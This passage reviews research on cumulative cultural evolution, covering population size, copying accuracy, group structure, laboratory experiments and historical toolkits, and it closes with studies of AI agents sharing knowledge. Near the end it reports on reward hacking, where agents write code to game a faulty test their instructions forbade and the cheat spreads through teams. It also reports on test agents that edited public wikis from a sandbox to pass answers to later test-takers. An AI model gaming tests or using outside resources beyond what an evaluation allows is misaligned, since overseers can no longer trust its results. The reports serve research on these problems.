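The undivided population could keep complex items, but when r was above 1 it lacked the variety to invent more of them. Subgroups of ten people had the variety but could not keep complex items, and they never did best. The best division was the one with the fewest subgroups that still supplied enough variety. Because only four divisions were tested, the true optimum at r = 1.6 could be 7 subgroups or 20.

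The optimum also depends on contact between subgroups. With ten subgroups and r = 1.6, raising the chance of a visit from 1% to 10% reduced complexity, because the subgroups became too similar. Whether two subgroups diverge depends on how quickly each makes discoveries compared with how quickly it hears of the other's. Suppose one subgroup has started on path A. The other will take 20 more steps on average to make its first discovery, which is equally likely to be on path A or path B. If the second subgroup hears about path A after 5 steps and follows it, there is only an 11% chance that it has already started on path B. If it hears after 40 steps, the chance is 43%. Subgroups that make discoveries slowly therefore need more isolation to diverge than those that make them quickly.

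Less contact isn't always better, however. In this simulation, it slowed progress but led to higher complexity in the end. Derex and colleagues also cite a 2017 model by Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman in which technology affects population size and an intermediate amount of migration works best.

The best number of subgroups should also depend on the error rate, but this is an inference from Derex and colleagues' rules, because they held the rate at 20% in these comparisons. If each letter had a 5% chance of disappearing, a learner would copy a 15-letter item intact 46% of the time, and a group of ten learners would almost certainly preserve it. Small subgroups would then be much less of a handicap, and when invention depends on variety, the best number of subgroups would probably be higher. More accurate copying could also make an undivided population less varied. When r was 1.3, a low error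 rate helped such a population, because people who miscopied an item sometimes continued along a different branch.

Derex and colleagues suggest that increased contact between separate groups, rather than population growth, may explain the burst of new technology in the Upper Palaeolithic. They also suggest that Europe's division into many states may have helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. The simulation makes both ideas plausible but doesn't test either, and 18th-century Europe differed from other regions in many ways besides being politically divided.

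### How fast a discovery spreads

Even a fully connected group can keep its variety if discoveries spread slowly. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (Cantor, Chimento and colleagues, 2021) simulated populations of 64, 144 and 324 people who had to develop two lines of products and then combine them. When inventors immediately shared every discovery with all their contacts, fully connected populations took an estimated 65% longer to combine the two lines than populations in which each person had a limited number of randomly chosen contacts. When people shared discoveries with one contact at a time, the difference was only 3%.

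This simulation has no copying errors, so the delay came from early convergence. The best number of contacts depended on population size, and chance differences between runs were much larger than the differences between the kinds of partly connected network. In the larger populations, clustered networks were the slowest to get the final product to most people, although they were typically the quickest to invent it when news passed to one person at a time.

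### The refinement paradox

In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) found that once a society has highly developed technology, its members often do best to copy without checking. This seems to conflict with the claim that copying everything from everyone can slow discovery.

A tournament with €25,000 in prize money received 51 entries, each a set of rules for how simulated people should spend their time. In each round, a person could discover a technique, copy one, refine one they already knew or use one. Only using a technique earned a payoff. Each refinement increased a technique's payoff, though by less than the one before, and anyone who copied the technique got the refined version. Each population had 100 people, who lived for 50 rounds on average. Those with higher average payoffs had more offspring, who usually inherited their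 rules.

Suppose a technique yields 10 units a round, and ten rounds of refinement would raise this to 12. A person who lives for 50 rounds and spends one learning the technique gains 490 units from using it in the other 49. If they refine it first, they have only 39 rounds left to use it and gain 468. Someone who copies the refined version in one round gains 49 × 12 = 588. Refining the technique therefore benefits those who copy it but leaves the person who refines it worse off. Miu and colleagues call this the refinement paradox.

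The best entries avoided the problem by refining only when it was likely to be worthwhile, for example when existing techniques were still crude. The refiner then benefited from the better technique for a while before others copied it. In 60% of the simulations that allowed refinement, techniques reached the highest possible level. At that point, the very simple strategy of copying one person once and using the result for life often did best. This strategy did worse than clever refining while techniques were crude. But when techniques were highly refined, almost anything a person copied was good, and looking for something better took time away from using it.

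Populations in the tournament converged just as the fully connected students did. As techniques improved, people used fewer of them and eventually forgot most of the rest. In one run, everyone ended up knowing and using the same single technique.

This convergence did less harm in the tournament than in Derex and Boyd's game. Nobody in the tournament could combine techniques, and refinement added the same amount to the payoff of any of them, so a population lost little by concentrating on one. In Derex and Boyd's game, the group neglected a path containing an ingredient it needed for its next invention. Miu and colleagues give the lack of recombination as one reason why their populations were less diverse than real societies.

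The tournament also measured how many people used each strategy, not how far the population's technology could advance. Derex and Boyd's students had good reason to copy one another because the path others had already explored gave better results at the time. Copying can be the best choice for each person and still leave the group without the variety it needs later.

### When copying becomes very accurate

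Contact between groups can protect knowledge, because if one group forgets something, another may still know it. This benefit shrinks as loss falls, because a small group with a reliable archive can keep its knowledge alone. Groups still need contact to combine their discoveries and avoid repeating one another's work. But frequent contact is as likely as before to draw everyone onto the same path, and perhaps more likely if accurate copying also makes discoveries spread faster. An archive can preserve techniques that people have abandoned, but not the ones they would have invented on a path that nobody followed. For example, the fully connected students who reached A3 had never discovered B3, so an archive could not have preserved it for them.

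A small experiment with language models fits this account. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) had groups of six copies of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, play a game of combining items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The models were slow to take up one another's discoveries, and it made no difference whether a group was fully or partly connected. Nisioti and colleagues then made copying perfect by automatically adding each new item to the inventories of all the finder's neighbours. Partly connected groups then discovered more than fully connected ones. The comparison used only ten trials, and a single GPT-3.5 explored no better than a player choosing at random, so the result is modest evidence about more capable systems.

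Accurate and rapid copying could also worsen the refinement paradox. In the tournament, refiners benefited only if they could use the improved technique for long enough before others had it. If everyone could copy an improvement perfectly as soon as it appeared, the refiner would do the work and gain no advantage. Miu and colleagues mention intellectual property rights as one way societies protect refiners, but these rights can also slow the spread of improvements.

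For some problems, more communication is simply better. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, studied groups of software agents that test possible answers and share the results. In one kind of problem, the answer consists of several parts, and ruling out one part eliminates every candidate that contains it. Wrong candidates then die out faster than they multiply if each agent hears from more than about

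d = 2L ln b / (mT)

others, where L is the number of possible parts, b is the number of new candidates that grow from each surviving one, m is the number of tests per agent per round, and T is the number of parts in the answer. With 46 possible parts, six in the answer, two new candidates from each survivor and one test a round, d is about 11. Agents that followed fixed rules behaved much as the formula predicts, whereas language models sometimes crowded onto the same candidates or failed to share their results.

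News of a partial success can lead everyone to try similar things, while news that something is impossible saves them from trying it without steering them toward any particular alternative. Controlling what people share may therefore be better than limiting how many people they talk to. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, which simulated ten players of the same item-combining game. They used a language model to write and improve rules for who should receive which information, based on what each player already knew.

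The best set of sharing rules led to 37% more discoveries than the best of five standard arrangements, which ranged from no sharing to heavy sharing at random. When Colas and colleagues kept the timing and recipients of the messages but chose the contents at random, the advantage disappeared. Players in this simulation could take in at most 20 messages a step and had to make an item themselves to keep it. No one has tested whether such rules would help as much in a group that can copy everything instantly.

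## Tests of the models on experiments and historical toolkits

Researchers have tested the models' predictions about population much more often than their predictions about copying accuracy. In the laboratory, people usually hold on to difficult skills better when they have more people to copy. In the historical data, larger farming societies tend to have more tools and more complicated ones, while most surveys of foragers find no link between population and toolkits.

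### Group size in the laboratory

Five experiments, published in four papers from 2010 to 2014, compared larger and smaller groups. Caldwell and Millen, Muthukrishna and colleagues, and Kempe and Mesoudi used transmission chains, in which each set of participants learns from the previous set. Derex and colleagues kept the same players together for a whole computer game.

| Experiment | Task | Comparison | Result |
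|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and Millen, 2010 | Paper aeroplanes | Fewer or more people to learn from | No benefit from having more |
| Derex and colleagues, 2013 | Virtual arrowheads and fishing nets | Groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 | Larger groups more often kept the harder skill |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2014 | Image editing | One or five models, ten generations | Skill improved only with five |
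| Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2014 | Climbing knots, starting from trained experts | One or five models | Skill declined faster with one |
| Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014 | Jigsaw puzzles, 80 participants | One or three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation | Later generations placed more pieces only with three |

The knot experiment comes closest to Henrich's account of how skills decay. By the last generation, everyone who had five models tied better knots than those who had one. But *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes each generation as having either one novice learning from one person or five novices learning from five, so the second kind of chain had both a larger population and more cultural parents per learner. Enquist and colleagues' model predicts a large effect from the number of parents alone. With p = 0.6, a skill dies out if each learner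 has one cultural parent, but 99% of learners acquire it if each has five. The experiment is good evidence that several models are better than one, but it can't show whether a population of 5,000 would do better than one of 500.

Derex and colleagues tested larger groups. Their 366 players, all male college students according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, began by watching demonstrations of two tools, a simple arrowhead and a complex net. The net earned more but was harder to make. Players could see how well others in their group were doing and choose whom to copy. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that small groups were much more likely to switch to the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to make the complex one.

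Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. The data can support opposite readings because a group can be judged by whether anyone in it keeps a skill or by how its typical member does. If each player, in a group of any size, has a 30% chance of still making nets at the end, at least one net-maker will remain in 51% of pairs and in 99.7% of groups of 16, even though the larger groups haven't helped anyone learn.

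In their reply, Derex and colleagues analyzed individual players, leaving out 36 who had "died" in the game. A player's chance of making nets rose with group size, but an effect at least that strong would appear about 11% of the time by luck. The individual data therefore show neither a clear benefit from larger groups nor the harm that Andersson and Read reported. The experiment does support the claim about groups, which is the relevant claim when asking whether a society still has a craft.

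### Why the experiments disagree

Henrich and colleagues think Caldwell and Millen found no effect because their task was too easy. This is consistent with the models. When p = 0.99 and each learner has one cultural parent, 90% of learners still have a skill after ten generations, so extra parents can make little difference.

Larger groups did worse in another experiment with paper aeroplanes, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). Planes flew further over the generations when each participant had one person to copy, but not when they had two or four. An easy task can explain a finding that group size made no difference, but not this result. The larger groups produced more varied planes, including better ones to copy, but an exploratory analysis suggested that participants couldn't keep so many designs in mind and became worse at picking out the good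 ones. Most of the theoretical models assume that a learner can look at another cultural parent without this difficulty.

Tasks also differ in whether learners can combine what they see from different people. Three half-finished jigsaws are likely to have different pieces in place, and a learner can use the pieces from all three. Two good paper aeroplanes are harder to combine, so seeing a second one helps only if it is better than the first and the learner notices. This difference could account for much of the disagreement between these experiments, though none of them tested it directly.

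The tasks may also be too easy, since participants have only minutes or hours and one determined person could complete many of the tasks alone, unlike the products of cumulative culture. In the 2019 experiment, chains with one model improved about as much as individuals who kept practising alone. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) compared groups with individuals who had the same total working time, and the individuals did much better, partly because people in groups have to divide their time between watching others and working. A group of five may therefore do better than one person who has an hour, but worse than one person who has five hours.

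### Toolkits in Oceania and elsewhere

Islands are useful for testing the effect of population size because the sea limits how many people share skills. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies in Oceania around the time of early European contact. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Across the ten societies, a tenfold larger population was associated with slightly less than twice as many kinds of tool.

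Contact with other islands seemed to matter too. Yap, which had a lot of contact, had 43 kinds of tool for about 4,800 people, whereas the more isolated Manus had 28 for 13,000.

Across only ten societies, the correlation between the logarithms of population and tool count is about 0.8. It is still about 0.7 without Hawaii, so the result doesn't depend on that one very large society. Without both Hawaii and Malekula it falls to about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance among eight societies.

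Larger samples have given mixed results. In 2011 Collard and colleagues found that population size predicted toolkits among 45 food-producing societies but not among 34 hunter-gatherer societies. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with more people had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, even after allowing for environmental risk.

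Among foragers, risk usually predicts toolkits better than population size does. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, people benefit from specialised and reliable equipment, and Inuit harpoons fit this explanation well. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that several surveys of hunter-gatherers support risk over population density. In *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016), Collard, Vaesen and colleagues argue that archaeologists should therefore stop using population size to explain the Palaeolithic, when everyone was a hunter-gatherer, and instead test it against rival explanations.

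In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) counted eight studies that had compared population with at least one other explanation. Two of these, Kline and Boyd's and the 2011 study of 45 food-producing societies, supported an effect of population. The other six did not, and in four of them toolkits varied only with environmental risk.

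### Counting the people who share skills

Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used the census population of each local group instead of N, the number of people who learn from one another. One sample from western North America counted nine Shoshone and four Paiute groups as separate societies. Yet Shoshone groups intermarried, formed alliances for raiding and held yearly rituals together. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money. If a bowmaker can learn from several neighbouring groups, the size of his own group is a poor measure of how many teachers he has.

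The census figures are doubtful. Nearly all the negative studies used numbers compiled by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues found 15 Californian groups for which another researcher had located actual counts, and Binford's figure matched the count for only one group. For the North Foothills Yokuts, he gives 360 people, but the count is 3,900. Errors of this size make a real correlation hard to detect. The six negative studies are also not independent, because several of them share much of their data.

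These are good reasons to give the negative studies less weight, but they also create a problem for the hypothesis. Its supporters can explain away a negative result by saying that the census missed the real network of learners, although the studies with positive results also relied on census populations. Henrich and colleagues reply that the positive studies sampled better-separated societies, such as islanders and the Mapuche of Chile, who lived between the Andes, the sea and a desert. That difference is plausible, but a fair test would decide who belongs to each network before looking at the tools, perhaps by recording trade, marriage and visits. Collard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use census figures because the number of interacting learners is hard to measure.

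### The other arguments of 2016

Vaesen and colleagues also challenged the assumptions of the two best-known models, Henrich's and that of Powell and colleagues. They first disputed the idea that learners seek out skilled people, citing studies of small-scale societies in which people learned mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill when everyone copied a parent.

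Henrich and colleagues answer that people learn from their parents first and later update what they know by copying someone better. Aka foragers in central Africa told interviewers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study noted that young men learned to hunt from great elephant hunters. Robert Aunger compared the food taboos of adults in the Congo Basin with those of their parents and found that they no longer matched. Interviews about who taught a skill may therefore capture only the first stage of learning. This evidence makes learning from parents alone look unrealistic, but it doesn't show that learners could find the best person in a population of thousands. A weaker preference for skilled people may be enough.

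Few studies have estimated α and β, the typical shortfall and the spread of results, for a real craft. Henrich and colleagues describe one, a 2015 study by Adrian Bell of women learning a weaving technique that had disappeared from Tonga after European contact and that weavers began to reconstruct from an old museum piece. The women's skills fit Henrich's lopsided Gumbel curve better than a normal curve. Bell's estimates suggested that the skill could decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Testing the model requires measurements like these, but Bell's study covers only one craft.

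A second dispute concerns what happens when people get worse at a skill. Vaesen and colleagues imagine fishers whose nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 after an epidemic. Henrich's account would suggest that the fishers switch to hand lines, but Vaesen and colleagues argue that they could instead practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch, since there are fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools fail completely when one part is missing. People who forget how to make bowstrings, for example, have no usable bows. Each argument is right about some technologies, since practice can compensate for a gradual decline in skill but helps less once nobody remembers a necessary step.

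Vaesen and colleagues also say that Powell and colleagues must assume that growing populations always choose more complex tools, though a harpoon with too many floats would be harder to use. Henrich and colleagues deny that Powell and colleagues' model contains this assumption, because its learners copy people who perform better, whether or not their tools are more complex. They are right about the equations, but the link from higher skill to new kinds of art and tools is still an informal argument, as it is in Henrich's model.

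Vaesen and colleagues object to Henrich's definition of a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. They say Querbes and colleagues got different results by defining complexity as interaction between parts. Henrich and colleagues respond that population size also mattered in the Querbes model when learners could identify the best teacher. They add that the surveys Vaesen and colleagues rely on don't measure interaction either, because they count tools and parts.

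According to Collard and colleagues, Powell and colleagues' own population estimates didn't match the archaeological dates for the appearance of modern behaviour in southern, northern or central Asia. Later estimates from whole genomes suggest that modern behaviour appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking, and in Europe when they were unusually small.

Henrich and colleagues reply that genetic data can be misleading. When groups become more isolated, genetic diversity across the whole population rises, and standard methods then estimate a larger population. But isolation also leaves learners with fewer people to copy, so a genetic estimate could show growth while the number of people sharing skills was falling. This objection weakens the evidence both for and against Powell and colleagues, who tried to avoid the problem by relying on regions where groups had mixed.

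Shellfish size gives a check on population density that doesn't depend on genes, because when more people gather shellfish, fewer of the animals live long enough to grow large. At sites in South Africa, average shellfish size didn't change until the Later Stone Age, after complex behaviour had appeared and disappeared several times. This suggests that local population density wasn't responsible for those earlier episodes, although shellfish size doesn't measure contact between groups.

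Specialisation could explain why population predicts toolkits among farmers but not among foragers. Large societies often have full-time smiths and carpenters, who can master harder techniques because they practise more. Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two positive studies in their count controlled for specialisation. Henrich and colleagues think specialisation arises partly because a growing body of knowledge becomes too large for one person to learn. If so, controlling for it would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow societies over time to see whether specialists or richer toolkits came first.

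Henrich and colleagues also complain that the critics left out evidence from languages and cities. In Polynesia, languages with more speakers gained new words faster, while those with fewer speakers lost words faster, much as the models of gain and loss predict. Larger cities also produce more patents. However, patents are weak evidence about foragers, because cities have specialised workers, universities and companies. Word counts match the models more closely, but a larger vocabulary isn't necessarily better.

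The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Henrich and colleagues say that nobody expects population size to be the only factor, and Vaesen and colleagues call its relationship with technological complexity inconsistent rather than absent. They still disagree about whether population size should be the default explanation when a technology appears or disappears, and the surveys don't justify that default for foragers.

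### Do complex tools need teaching?

If accurate copying makes accumulation possible, preventing people from copying closely should stop tools from improving. Experiments have often failed to show this. People improved paper aeroplanes, spaghetti towers and home-made baskets without teaching or a chance to watch others work, but they needed such help to improve stone tools and virtual fishing nets.

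In *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution* (2020), Lucas, Kings and colleagues compared an easy tool and a hard one under the same conditions. Participants had five minutes to make either a floating container from a sheet of waterproof paper or a basket from 30 pipe cleaners that would carry as many marbles as possible. A pilot study had shown that people could reproduce the paper containers just by looking at them. They needed the maker's help to reproduce the baskets, because the fuzzy wires hid how the parts joined.

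The experiment had 60 chains of ten people. In some chains, participants could only inspect finished tools. In others they could watch the makers at work, and in a third set earlier participants gave spoken advice. Participants in the chains had access to this information for seven minutes. Another 24 people worked alone and made ten tools each.

The paper containers improved equally well under all conditions. The baskets improved more slowly in chains where people only inspected or watched than among people working alone. With teaching, a chain of ten novices did about as well as one person with ten tries. Teaching was clearly more effective than watching, but its advantage over inspecting finished baskets was small enough to be due to chance. Watching was no better than inspecting. Lucas and colleagues conclude that culture could have begun to accumulate without teaching, and that people's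 growing dependence on complex tools then favoured better teaching. Their results fit that idea, but ten chains per condition are too few to establish it firmly.

If simple tools can improve without teaching, they can become complex enough to make teaching worthwhile. This would help with the paradox that Andersson raised, in which accurate copying has to evolve before the technology that makes it useful.

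The result for watching is surprising because imitation is central to Tomasello's ratchet. Helen Wasielewski found the opposite when groups built weight-bearing devices from reeds and clay. Groups that could watch the building process improved, and those that saw only finished devices did not. In a computer experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), players who saw every ingredient in a recipe could easily reproduce the item, while the others had to guess what was missing. These results suggest that learners need the information they can't get from the finished product, and that the best way to get it varies. A demonstration may be enough for reeds and clay, while a tangle of pipe cleaners may need an explanation.

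This is hard to turn into a general rule because, as Lucas and colleagues point out, there is no objective measure of task complexity. If people manage a task without teaching, researchers can therefore always decide afterwards that it was simple.

### What a fidelity score measures

Charbonneau (2019), in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, argues that researchers use "fidelity" to mean three things: how closely one learner's version matches the original, how reliably a method such as imitation passes on a particular tradition, or how accurately a whole species copies in general. He accepts the first two as useful for explaining why traditions last. People use the third to explain why only humans have sustained cumulative culture, but he thinks it doesn't currently have a clear meaning.

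A fidelity score depends on how finely someone describes the behaviour. Suppose a pupil follows all four main stages of making a bow but performs only 12 of the 20 cuts, bends and knots in the same way as the master. The fidelity is 100% by the first description and 60% by the second. Both are correct, and a comparison between a bowmaker and a nut-cracking chimpanzee could favour either one, depending on the level of detail. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes* (2021) provides a real example. Participants practised a short piece of music until they had played the notes in the right order ten times in a row. This meant that the order of the notes was passed on faithfully, while the timing was free to change.

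Charbonneau notes that a book by Laland ranks species on a single scale of fidelity without measurements to support the ranking. Such a scale works only if the fidelity of each way of learning stays the same whatever people copy. The basket experiment is evidence against this, since inspecting a finished tool worked well for paper and less well for pipe cleaners.

Part of this difficulty doesn't arise in the models, because p refers to a single trait, but someone still has to define what counts as having that trait. For example, p may be 0.9 for "a bow that can kill a deer" but 0.3 for "a bow with this exact lashing". For a model of accumulation, the sensible test is whether the learner's version is good enough for the next improvement to build on. But a value of p chosen this way applies only to one trait in one setting, while the larger argument about human uniqueness needs a measure of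 how faithfully humans copy in general.

### Which predictions have held up

Derex treats population size as one of the core ideas of the field, and the need for accurate copying as an open question. He also describes a continuing debate about the role of understanding in improving technology. Technology can improve without people knowing why it works, as long as they keep copying the most successful versions, but the experiments don't rule out that understanding helps. He thinks some of these disputes persist because researchers lack a clear definition of cumulative culture. Recent work puts more weight on whether a culture can keep producing new and increasingly varied things than on whether it improves. Most experiments can't test whether a culture can do this, because they give everyone one task with one score.

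Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, found too little evidence to say whether technologies generally become more complex over time. The few available datasets weren't representative, and they measured different kinds of complexity. The models concern how fast complexity grows and when it stops, so testing them requires long, comparable records, not just agreement that a computer is more complex than a hand axe.

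| Prediction | Standing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People keep difficult skills better when they have several others to copy | Supported | Knots, jigsaws and image editing, with a contrary result for paper aeroplanes |
| Learners prefer to copy successful people | Supported | Many laboratory experiments and some field studies |
| Simple tools can improve without close copying | Supported | Paper containers, spaghetti towers and baskets |
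| Partly separate groups find more when an invention needs several lines of work | Supported in a few games | Derex and Boyd's remedy game |
| Larger populations have richer toolkits | Contested | Positive for farmers and islanders, mostly negative for foragers |
| Population growth brought about modern behaviour | Contested | Conflicting dates and population estimates |
| Complex tools need teaching or imitation in order to improve | Contested | Baskets, reed-and-clay devices, stone tools |
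| A skill lasts only if pn is above 1 | Untested | No experiment has varied p and n around the threshold |
| Copying errors limit how complex a craft can become | Untested | Nobody has measured fidelity over many generations |
| A small fall in the loss rate can turn a plateau into lasting growth | Untested | Loss rates in real societies are unknown |

A laboratory experiment could test the prediction about pn by giving learners tasks of different difficulty and different numbers of people to copy.

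## What AI systems copy exactly and what they still lose

Copying an AI model's weights copies the skills stored in them exactly, so p is 1 and the loss rate is close to zero as long as somebody keeps the file. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that this gives digital minds a large advantage over people. Many copies of one model can learn from different data and share what they learned through their weights, while people have to explain things to each other slowly in words.

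But weights contain only what a model learned in training. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, also learn things during a task, such as that a website is broken or a method fails. This knowledge is lost when the task ends unless the agent saves it, usually in notes, or someone trains the model on it.

| Where the knowledge is | What copying does | How the knowledge can still be lost |
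|---|---|---|
| Weights and other files | Duplicates everything exactly | Someone deletes every copy, or the knowledge goes out of date |
| Notes and summaries | Duplicates the text exactly | The writer leaves something out, or nobody finds the note |
| What an agent works out during a task | Nothing, until someone saves it or trains it in | The task ends |

A summary can carry only limited information, like the channel in Prystawski and colleagues' simulation, and its writer also has to guess what the next agent will need.

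In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions from inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the test destroyed after the last question. Agents used the wikis to leave questions and answers for others taking the same test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the agents' 13,661 edits, made under 3,099 usernames, in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*.

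The agents remembered nothing afterwards, so they could pass on only what they had written down. A typical username was active for two hours, while a typical page lasted about 15 days before the moderator deleted it. But 88% of the pages had no link from any other page. When agents added to a page that was new to them, it was among the latest 100 edits 89% of the time. Nobody recorded what the agents read, but older pages probably went mostly unread, even though their text was intact.

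Access also mattered in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation of a population of language-model agents. Culture accumulated when the population survived, the agents didn't have too much to keep track of, and they could still reach what others had made. But in the item-combining game that Nisioti and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5, models connected to everyone in their group took longer to copy a neighbour's discovery, possibly because they had more to read.

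### Do groups of AI agents accumulate knowledge?

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tested this by training four small language models as a group. In each round, a program generated mathematics problems close to the limit of what the group could solve, and each model worked on them independently. A solution was kept only if all the other models judged it correct. The models then ranked the remaining solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best went into a shared store. Once the store held 1,024 solutions, each model trained on them, which changed its weights. The models had different designs, so they couldn't exchange weights and had to learn from one another's written work.

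Zhuang compared the group with six methods that train a model alone. The scores are averages over four tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Before this training | Best method for training alone | Trained in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

Even Gemma, the strongest model, did 5 points better in the group than alone, so the group did more than help weaker models catch up. It reached a level that none of its members reached alone. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments of accumulation beyond a single agent. But Zhuang doesn't report how much computing each method used, so some of the advantage could come from extra work, as it can when groups of people compete with individuals.

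Zhuang also removed parts of the system one at a time. The full system averaged 54.8, compared with 49.6 without the shared store and 45.5 without training on the solutions, so changing the weights mattered more than keeping the written record. But training isn't exact copying, since the four models still had quite different scores after learning from the same store.

Removing the checks by other models lowered the average the most, to 37.8, which is below the 41.5 the four models averaged before any of this training. Accumulating unchecked solutions was apparently worse than accumulating nothing. A wrong solution with a 30% chance of fooling each of three checkers will fool all three only 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. This may partly explain why a mixed group improved faster than groups of models of similar size.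 Checking should be easier in mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, than in most other fields.

A group may also develop a wider range of technology without making a better single product. *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry from the technology research institute Envisioning, describes a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hundreds of initially identical agents built devices in a shared world and wrote programs to control them. The researchers then removed the agents and tested whether the devices still worked under disturbances the agents had never seen.

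Agents reused technology mostly after seeing an existing device, not after hearing about it from another agent. They could also run an inherited control program directly, without reconstructing it from a description. Together they produced a broader and more resilient set of technologies than agents searching alone, even compared with the best result from many separate searches. But agents searching alone remained competitive on the single strongest device. The simulation is therefore evidence that a group can accumulate a wider range of technology than one agent can, but not clear evidence that the group's best device is better.

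*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that agents searching for better models of an exotic electronic state also did better in groups than in isolation, given the same instructions, quota and tools. On one problem, the best score was 7.1 with 5 agents, 10.6 with 18 and 10.8 with 48, though a separately marked run with 18 agents reached only 4.4. On another, groups of all three sizes scored about 16. The paper attributes the groups' success to breadth, recombination and agents building on one another's findings. Breadth alone could explain part of the advantage, because a larger group can try more things even if its members never communicate.

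Other experiments have tested whether a group can keep knowledge, but not whether that knowledge improves. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a shared text store that decayed. The agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next and were told little more than to explore, play and continue their work. As a text aged, the chance that the system would corrupt any given letter or digit rose to 50% at ten cycles. At about 16 cycles, the system deleted the text.

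Although computers can copy text perfectly, the three agents had to choose what to preserve because each could write only 5,000 characters per cycle. Even if they wrote nothing new and rewrote old text every three cycles, before much of it decayed, they could keep at most 45,000 characters in good condition.

Jones and Hauert ran the system ten times for 100 cycles. The agents repeatedly reread, summarised and rewrote the store, and some invented names lasted for almost a whole run. Groups that wrote new summaries each cycle found corruption in 5–18% of the stored text they read, compared with 38–52% for groups that kept adding to long old entries.

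Jones and Hauert set aside any term that appeared in more than one run, to separate shared culture from the models' writing habits. This measure is imperfect, because the remaining terms include ordinary words such as "Earth" and "Latin" as well as "Ghost-Orchard". A comparison with shuffled versions of the text gave further evidence that themes lasted longer than any single entry. The experiment shows that knowledge can outlast both its authors and its original records. It doesn't show that the group accumulated more than one agent could alone, because the group had no task to improve at and Jones and Hauert didn't test a single agent. They also never ran the system without decay, so decay may not have caused the behaviour.

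Agents can also learn a skill they seem unable to invent. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms, the other knew the remedies, and every character they sent used up treatment time. When agents had a budget of 150 characters and could discuss their performance between rounds, strong models developed short codes that people couldn't understand. Weaker models, such as Qwen3-32B, kept using English under the same conditions.

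Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer. The newcomer could see messages and actions from earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on what the terms meant. Newcomers, including weaker models that had failed to invent a language, learned the pair's language anyway. They asked fewer questions when they had seen more earlier rounds, and asked more often about a term when they couldn't work out its meaning from its parts.

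The weaker models thus gained a language they hadn't managed to create, which is one requirement for cumulative culture. But a pair of strong models had developed that language within 15 rounds, and the weaker models could learn it without anyone improving it. The result therefore shows transmission but doesn't show accumulation beyond what the original agents could do.

### Errors spread along with knowledge

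An exact copy of a file includes its mistakes, and agents can also learn bad methods from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could pass the test only by writing code to game it, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

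Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent that cheated alone or after seeing a planted example wrote original code, so those that saw the example had learned the method rather than just copied the file.

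Rejecting the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method, and a rejected cheat can still supply the method. In Zhuang's system, by contrast, rejected solutions never entered the shared store, so the models couldn't train on them. A group may therefore need to hide bad examples as well as identify them.

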